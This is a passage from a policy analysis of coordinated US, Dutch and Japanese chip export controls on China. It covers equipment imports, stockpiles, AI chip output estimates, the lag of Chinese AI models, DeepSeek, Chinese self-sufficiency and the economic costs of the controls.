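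But an exemption would not have removed the Dutch government's own reasons for intervening. The executives' complaint about the wafer orders concerned Zhang's private business interests, and moving production to China would have worried the government with or without an American rule. Lack of warning is not a full explanation either. Dutch officials knew about the rule before Nexperia's customers did, but they had no agreement with Washington on how to apply it to a company that Europe's car industry needed.

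China's ban is also hard to explain by the American rule alone. That rule affected subsidiaries of listed companies in many countries, while the ban applied only to Nexperia's Chinese operations and came four days after the Dutch order. Tan considers the ban a likely response to American policy, but the choice of target is at least as strong evidence that China was responding to the Dutch intervention. Consultation between Washington and The Hague would have prevented the ban only if it had led the Dutch government not to intervene.

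A joint threat of retaliation might have made China hesitate, but the allies would have needed to agree on it before October. Some would probably have been reluctant to risk their exports over what the Dutch government itself described as a problem of company management. China relaxed the ban after a bilateral deal in which the United States suspended the 50 percent rule. The deal ended the worst of the shortage within weeks, without joint allied retaliation, but it also showed Beijing that pressure on European carmakers could be useful in talks with Washington.

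Coordination could more easily have limited the damage. Nexperia's chips are cheap, so carmakers could have kept several months' supply for a small fraction of the cost of a stopped production line. Governments could have helped by asking which companies relied on the Chinese plant before changing the rules for its owner. To withstand a longer interruption, carmakers would have needed approved packaging plants outside China.

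## What the evidence shows about the effect of coordinated chip controls

Judging coordinated chip controls requires knowing whether allies adopted matching rules, whether China then bought less, whether its capabilities fell behind where they would otherwise have been, and what the controls cost. Public records document the rules and sales fairly well, but the effect on capabilities is harder to judge because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have achieved without the controls.

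### Did allies adopt matching rules?

The Netherlands and Japan have matched the American rules for the most advanced lithography machines and many other tools, and some of the Dutch controls now apply throughout the EU. Neither country has matched the American restrictions on servicing or on sales of ordinary equipment to advanced factories.

The two governments are slightly stricter than their published lists suggest. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, draws on sales data the committee obtained from the five largest toolmakers. It reports that both governments also restrict some tools for particular Chinese customers, but no ally had stopped all tools and services to the companies on American lists. *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky, 2026) finds the same pattern across the G7, whose members have tightened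 their own controls faster than they have coordinated them.

### Did China buy fewer machines?

China has imported more chipmaking equipment since the controls began. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024), written for the Washington research group Silverado Policy Accelerator, compiles the totals up to 2023 from customs data. The later totals come from Silverado's 2025 report of the same title and its *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026).

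| Year | China's equipment imports | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $38.6 billion | Last full year before the October 2022 controls |
| 2022 | $35.0 billion | Japan about a third; American, South Korean and Dutch supplies each down more than 20% |
| 2023 | $42.5 billion | Japan $11.1 billion; Netherlands $7.5 billion; Singapore $6.9 billion; United States $5.9 billion; South Korea $2.7 billion |
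| 2024 | $49.2 billion | Japan $14.3 billion, followed by the Netherlands, Singapore and the United States |
| 2025 | $51.1 billion | Japan and the Netherlands, followed by Singapore and the United States (9%, or about $4.6 billion) |

The supplier details for 2022 are from the Chinese trade news site ijiwei. The Japanese figure for 2024 is from TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025), which uses a slightly lower total of $47.1 billion. The customs categories include some machines for making solar panels, so all these figures are approximate.

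China's equipment imports fell at first. In the last quarter of 2022, American equipment exports to China were 50 percent lower than a year earlier and Dutch exports were 44 percent lower, according to DIGITIMES. The chip industry was also entering a downturn, so the new American controls were only one cause.

The buying surge came in the second half of 2023, as the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. Lithography machines contributed most to that year's growth. The Dutch licence requirement began in September, but ASML had permission to keep shipping until the end of the year. Taipei Times (2024) reported that China's lithography imports from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion in December, almost 11 times as much as a year earlier.

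Buying continued after the deadline because many useful machines were still outside the controls. South China Morning Post's *Chinese imports of chip gear hit record US$26 billion this year* reported that ASML's Chinese sales in the second quarter of 2024 consisted of unrestricted older systems. Chinese companies also had reason to expect more controls, because American officials had said since 2022 that they would update the rules every year. Rogowsky lists such signals among the weaknesses of American policy because they give buyers time to stockpile.

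By 2025 Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment had stopped growing. Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the industry association SEMI. Equipment sales in China were $49.3 billion, almost the same as in 2024, while world sales grew 15 percent, so China's share fell from about 42 to 36 percent. The controls may have contributed, but China had already bought several years' worth of some machines, and the AI boom was raising demand elsewhere.

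### Did allied companies replace American ones?

The American share of China's equipment imports fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2025. Much of this drop reflects American companies moving production abroad rather than backfilling. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which uses a narrower count of equipment than Silverado does, found that direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore, where Applied Materials and KLA have factories, rose 17 percent to $5.7 billion. Imports from Malaysia, where Lam Research is expanding, more than doubled to $3.4 billion. The three companies together earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years.

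CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traced the same shift over a longer period. The three companies' equipment sales to China rose from 1.1 times the value of all American equipment exports to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally moved much of this business abroad to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from American soil. Customs data therefore cannot show how much business passed from American companies to Dutch and Japanese ones.

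The House Select Committee on the CCP found that three American chip toolmakers' sales to Chinese organisations already on an American restriction list fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to such organisations, to about $4.2 billion.

Only part of that increase can be backfilling. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the total, and its main products are lithography machines, which no American company makes. The $1.23 billion from Tokyo Electron is a better upper limit, because that company competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam. The United States also added companies to its lists during those years, so some sales to existing customers were newly counted as sales to restricted companies.

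The committee also found a gap that allied rules could not have closed. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the United States listed only later rose by about $2 billion. Restrictions on named companies stop working when unlisted companies take over their work, and Lam may have been selling to such substitutes. The committee did not claim that Lam broke any law.

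### How large are the stockpiles?

Chinese factories bought machines faster than they could install them. In July 2024 the chief executives of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb their purchases, according to CSIS. A Lam executive described similar behaviour the next month. YMTC, a Chinese flash storage maker, keeps its first two factories running on stockpiled foreign tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*.

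The Dutch news site IO+ reports that YMTC and CXMT have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. This claim is plausible but much less certain than the general pattern, because customs records show the value of the machines that enter China but not how many are still in storage or which companies hold them.

Even with an accurate count, how long a stockpile lasts would depend on how fast the company installs the machines. A company with 60 spare machines could expand for three years if it installed 20 a year, but for only 18 months if it installed 40. Nikkei Asia reports that YMTC and CXMT have been launching their largest expansions yet in response to the worldwide memory shortage. A company with a stockpile would also still need its machines serviced.

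### Comparing jointly and unevenly controlled machines

If coordination matters, China should have had more trouble obtaining machines that the allies control together than machines they control unevenly. The evidence broadly fits this.

| Equipment | Controls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands has refused licences since 2019, at American urging | ASML has sold none to China; a Chinese prototype has made no chips |
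| Newer immersion DUV machines | American and Dutch controls since 2023 | Chinese orders for two leading ASML models fell to zero in 2024 |
| Older immersion DUV machines | American licences for advanced factories since late 2023; Dutch licences since September 2024, but no general ban | Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 |
| Etching and deposition tools | American rules stricter than Japanese and Dutch ones | Chinese toolmakers gained world market share between 2019 and 2024 |

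The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of immersion machine, because ASML makes both and sells them to many of the same customers. The controls stopped sales of the newer models to China, so Chinese factories bought a close substitute, the older NXT:1980i, which can also produce 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, by number of machines, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In 2025, only certain Chinese companies were barred from buying the NXT:1980i.

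The EUV case is weaker evidence for coordination than it appears, because the Netherlands could block sales to China by itself. EUV machines are also so hard to build that China might have failed to make one by now even if ASML had sold them there.

The comparison with etching and deposition tools is also hard to interpret. Georgetown University's CSET found that China gained market share in six segments between 2019 and 2024, including etching, deposition and testing. In lithography, the Netherlands gained 11 percentage points of market share, about as much as Japan lost. Uneven controls may have helped Chinese makers of etching tools by removing American competitors, but their gains could also reflect that etching tools are easier to copy than lithography machines.

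### How many AI chips can China make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected three of them:

| Estimate | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US government | No more than 200,000 |
| Press reports | Equivalent to 250,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Highest analysis cited | 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if HBM stays scarce |

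The committee estimates American companies' 2025 output of AI chips for data centres in the United States at more than 14 million. That is 17 times the highest estimate of Chinese output and 70 times the lowest. Many of the American chips are also two to four times as powerful as Huawei's best.

The 14 million figure looks high. Nvidia reported shipping only about 7 million chips of its two latest generations worldwide by October 2025, so the committee's number probably includes many chips from other designers or counts Nvidia's differently. But even if the true figure were 3 million, American companies would have added almost four times as many chips as the highest estimate for Huawei.

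SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV. The German research institute MERICS puts it roughly five years behind TSMC, which introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and has since moved to 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. Chinese chipmakers plan to expand capacity at 7 and even 5 nanometres, according to Nikkei Asia. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020, so a Chinese factory that started doing the same in 2026 would be about six years behind.

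SMIC does not publish its yields, the share of chips on each wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier. At 40 percent, a factory needs two and a half wafers to make as many working chips as a perfect process would make from one. The doubling in yield raised Huawei's output of working chips per wafer as much as doubling the number of machines would have raised its total output.

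Since the December 2024 controls on HBM, memory may have become a tighter limit on Chinese output than logic chips. CXMT plans to produce HBM3, the generation of memory Nvidia's H100 used in 2022, by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice the forecast in the table. Which figure is closer will probably depend on HBM supply.

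China's total computing power also includes the foreign chips that its companies use. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The Ascend 910C has roughly two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so 250,000 of them would add the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s, or 8 percent of that total. China's computing power therefore still depends mainly on imported chips and older stocks.

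As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power on Epoch's separate list of large computing clusters, and China had 15 percent. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese owners have reason to hide clusters built with restricted chips. The American lead is large by every available measure, but its exact size is uncertain.

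### The gap in AI models

Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading models. It tested them only on cyber tasks, so the result may not hold for other skills. In early 2026 Epoch AI calculated from a combined index of many tests that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

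A gap measured in months can be misleading because, if models improve faster each year, a seven-month delay covers a bigger difference in ability than it used to. Such tests also do not measure how many people or automated agents a country can serve with its models, which depends heavily on the number of chips.

DeepSeek's R1 model became the best-known argument against the controls in January 2025, when it came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

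The $5.6 million figure is evidence of efficiency, but it covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and buying the chips cost much more. Nvidia had designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to comply with the October 2022 controls, and BIS did not restrict it until October 2023. DeepSeek therefore showed what good engineers could do with American chips that the first rules allowed, but not that they could have done the same with Chinese chips.

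DeepSeek's success weakens the claim that limiting chips reliably limits the quality of a country's best model. Better methods can replace some computing power, and developers can learn from rivals' published research. OpenAI also claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which chip controls would not prevent. But DeepSeek could probably do more with more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

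### The missing comparison

China produces few AI chips, but this does not prove that the controls are the reason. China was trying to replace foreign chips and machines long before 2022. According to CSIS, it set a goal of self-sufficiency in 2006 and detailed targets in 2015. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

The 2015 plan called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion machines. The company aims to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and still imports some critical parts from Japan, according to TrendForce (2026). ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. Beijing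 wants an EUV machine to be producing chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*.

China is therefore only a little behind the dates it set before the controls, though five machines a year with foreign parts is much less than its planners intended. The dates alone don't show how much the controls slowed China. The controls may have made little difference, or China's extra spending since 2018 might have put it well ahead of schedule if foreign companies had still been free to supply parts and advice.

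Measuring the effect of coordination also requires comparing joint controls with American controls alone. Suppose China would have made 1 million AI chips in a year without controls, 600,000 under American controls alone, and 250,000 under joint controls. Joint controls would then have reduced China's output by 750,000 chips, with coordination accounting for 350,000 of that reduction. Observers see only the actual output of 250,000 and have to estimate the other two output figures.

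The importance of coordination probably varies by product. In lithography, coordination explains nearly all the effect of the controls, because the United States makes no comparable machines. For HBM, Washington restricted South Korean exports through the foreign direct product rule and did not need a matching Korean law. For etching tools, the effect of the American controls depends on how much Tokyo Electron and Chinese companies can supply instead.

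Researchers can better judge the effect of the controls by comparing affected technologies with similar unaffected ones. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares changes in patent applications between the fields that American restrictions targeted and other fields. It covers applications in China by American, other foreign and Chinese applicants, and Chinese applications to the American and European patent offices and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

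American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the targeted fields, relative to other fields. Applications by other foreigners did not fall significantly, which fits the pattern of American companies pulling back while allied companies stayed. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because they expected to sell less in the United States. A patent application mainly shows that a company wants legal protection in a market, so the study is better evidence about commercial ties than about how good Chinese technology has become.

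### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls give China the motive and the customers to build its own industry. The motive grew after April 2018, when the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American suppliers, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so the fear of future controls was enough to prompt the campaign.

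Chinese toolmakers have also grown quickly. They supplied 6 percent of their home market in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The share has since passed 30 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, although the two sources may not count equipment the same way. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that Naura rose from eighth to fifth among the world's toolmakers between 2022 and 2025. YMTC's third factory gets more than half its tools from Chinese companies.

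The controls helped new Chinese toolmakers by giving them captive customers. Before the controls, a Chinese factory could buy reliable American machines, so it had little reason to risk losing output by trying an unproven domestic one. Once it could not buy American machines, it had to use domestic ones and help their makers correct the faults. Subsidies alone had not created that kind of cooperation on the same scale.

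CSIS's main reply is that wanting to replace foreign machines does not make China able to do so. China came to dominate solar panels and became a leader in electric cars without facing American export controls, partly by learning from foreign companies that worked there. Before October 2022, American toolmakers could train Chinese engineers, sell parts to Chinese toolmakers and do research for Chinese chip factories, but the controls made much of that help illegal.

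CSIS also examined the accounts of eight large listed Chinese toolmakers. Their research spending grew very rapidly both before and after the controls, but more slowly after 2021, which is hard to explain if the controls simply caused the boom. CSIS acknowledges, though, that stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. It also left out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and SMEE, which do not publish comparable accounts, and its data end in 2024, before the domestic share passed 30 percent.

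CSIS argues that selling China more would not preserve the American lead. It gives the hypothetical example of nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while still subsidising its own shipyards. The example is a good answer to the claim that sales would make China give up its ambitions. But critics of the controls can argue more modestly that private Chinese factories choose machines partly on cost and quality, so cheaper or better foreign ones can delay their switch to domestic suppliers even if the government's goal never changes.

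The evidence suggests that the controls increased demand for Chinese tools and reduced the foreign help available to Chinese toolmakers. The extra demand may well have mattered more in etching and deposition, where Chinese companies were already competent, while the loss of foreign optics and light sources probably matters more in lithography. Uneven controls are the worst for the allies, because they give Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic tools but still let Chinese toolmakers buy foreign parts. Kevin Kurland, the former BIS official, told Nikkei Asia that Europe and Japan can supply many of the parts that American companies may not sell to listed Chinese toolmakers.

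Controlling more of those parts would directly test the argument that controls mainly help China. If Chinese companies' production of immersion machines stalled without Japanese components, that argument would be much weaker.

### What the controls have cost

The toolmakers have lost less revenue than they feared. The five largest earned $38 billion from China in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022. Over the same period, the three American companies' sales to listed Chinese organisations fell by about $1 billion a year, but they sold more to other Chinese customers. These figures don't account for the sales growth they might have had from advanced factories without the controls.

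Equipment sales lost in China may also move elsewhere. ASML's Roger Dassen told analysts in 2024 that the company forecasts world demand for wafers and that it does not matter which country makes them. By this reasoning, if a Chinese factory cannot make an advanced chip, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea will buy machines to make it. The argument is strongest for companies like ASML that have few competitors. A small supplier whose main customers are in China cannot count on winning the replacement orders.

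American companies that supplied Chinese organisations lost about 2.5 percent of their market value on average, or $130 billion in total, when new export controls on those customers were announced. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated the losses in a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by comparing the suppliers' share prices with those of similar companies around each announcement. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing later declined as well, and the researchers found little sign that the suppliers replaced their Chinese customers with buyers in the United States or friendly countries.

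The study covers many industries and controls, so it does not isolate the effect of the chip rules or of allied coordination. A fall in share price also reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong, as the toolmakers' later sales to China suggest. But the losses in profit and employment are evidence that the controls did harm some suppliers.

American workers also suffered when toolmakers expanded in Singapore and Malaysia instead of at home. The December 2024 rules reduced the incentive to move by covering many machines shipped from those countries. But factories already there are unlikely to return, and some Chinese customers now demand that suppliers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the work, according to CSIS.

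The greatest harm to allies has come from Chinese retaliation, especially the restrictions on rare earths and Nexperia's chips. The controls may also harm allies more slowly, by making their carmakers and other manufacturers more dependent on China for the older chips they use most. China is still free to make these chips, and its factories bought many less advanced machines when they could not buy the most advanced ones. Silverado Policy Accelerator cites a Bloomberg forecast that China will have more than 40 percent of world capacity for chips of 28 nanometres and larger by the early 2030s. China would probably have expanded that capacity anyway, but the controls pushed more of its investment in that direction.
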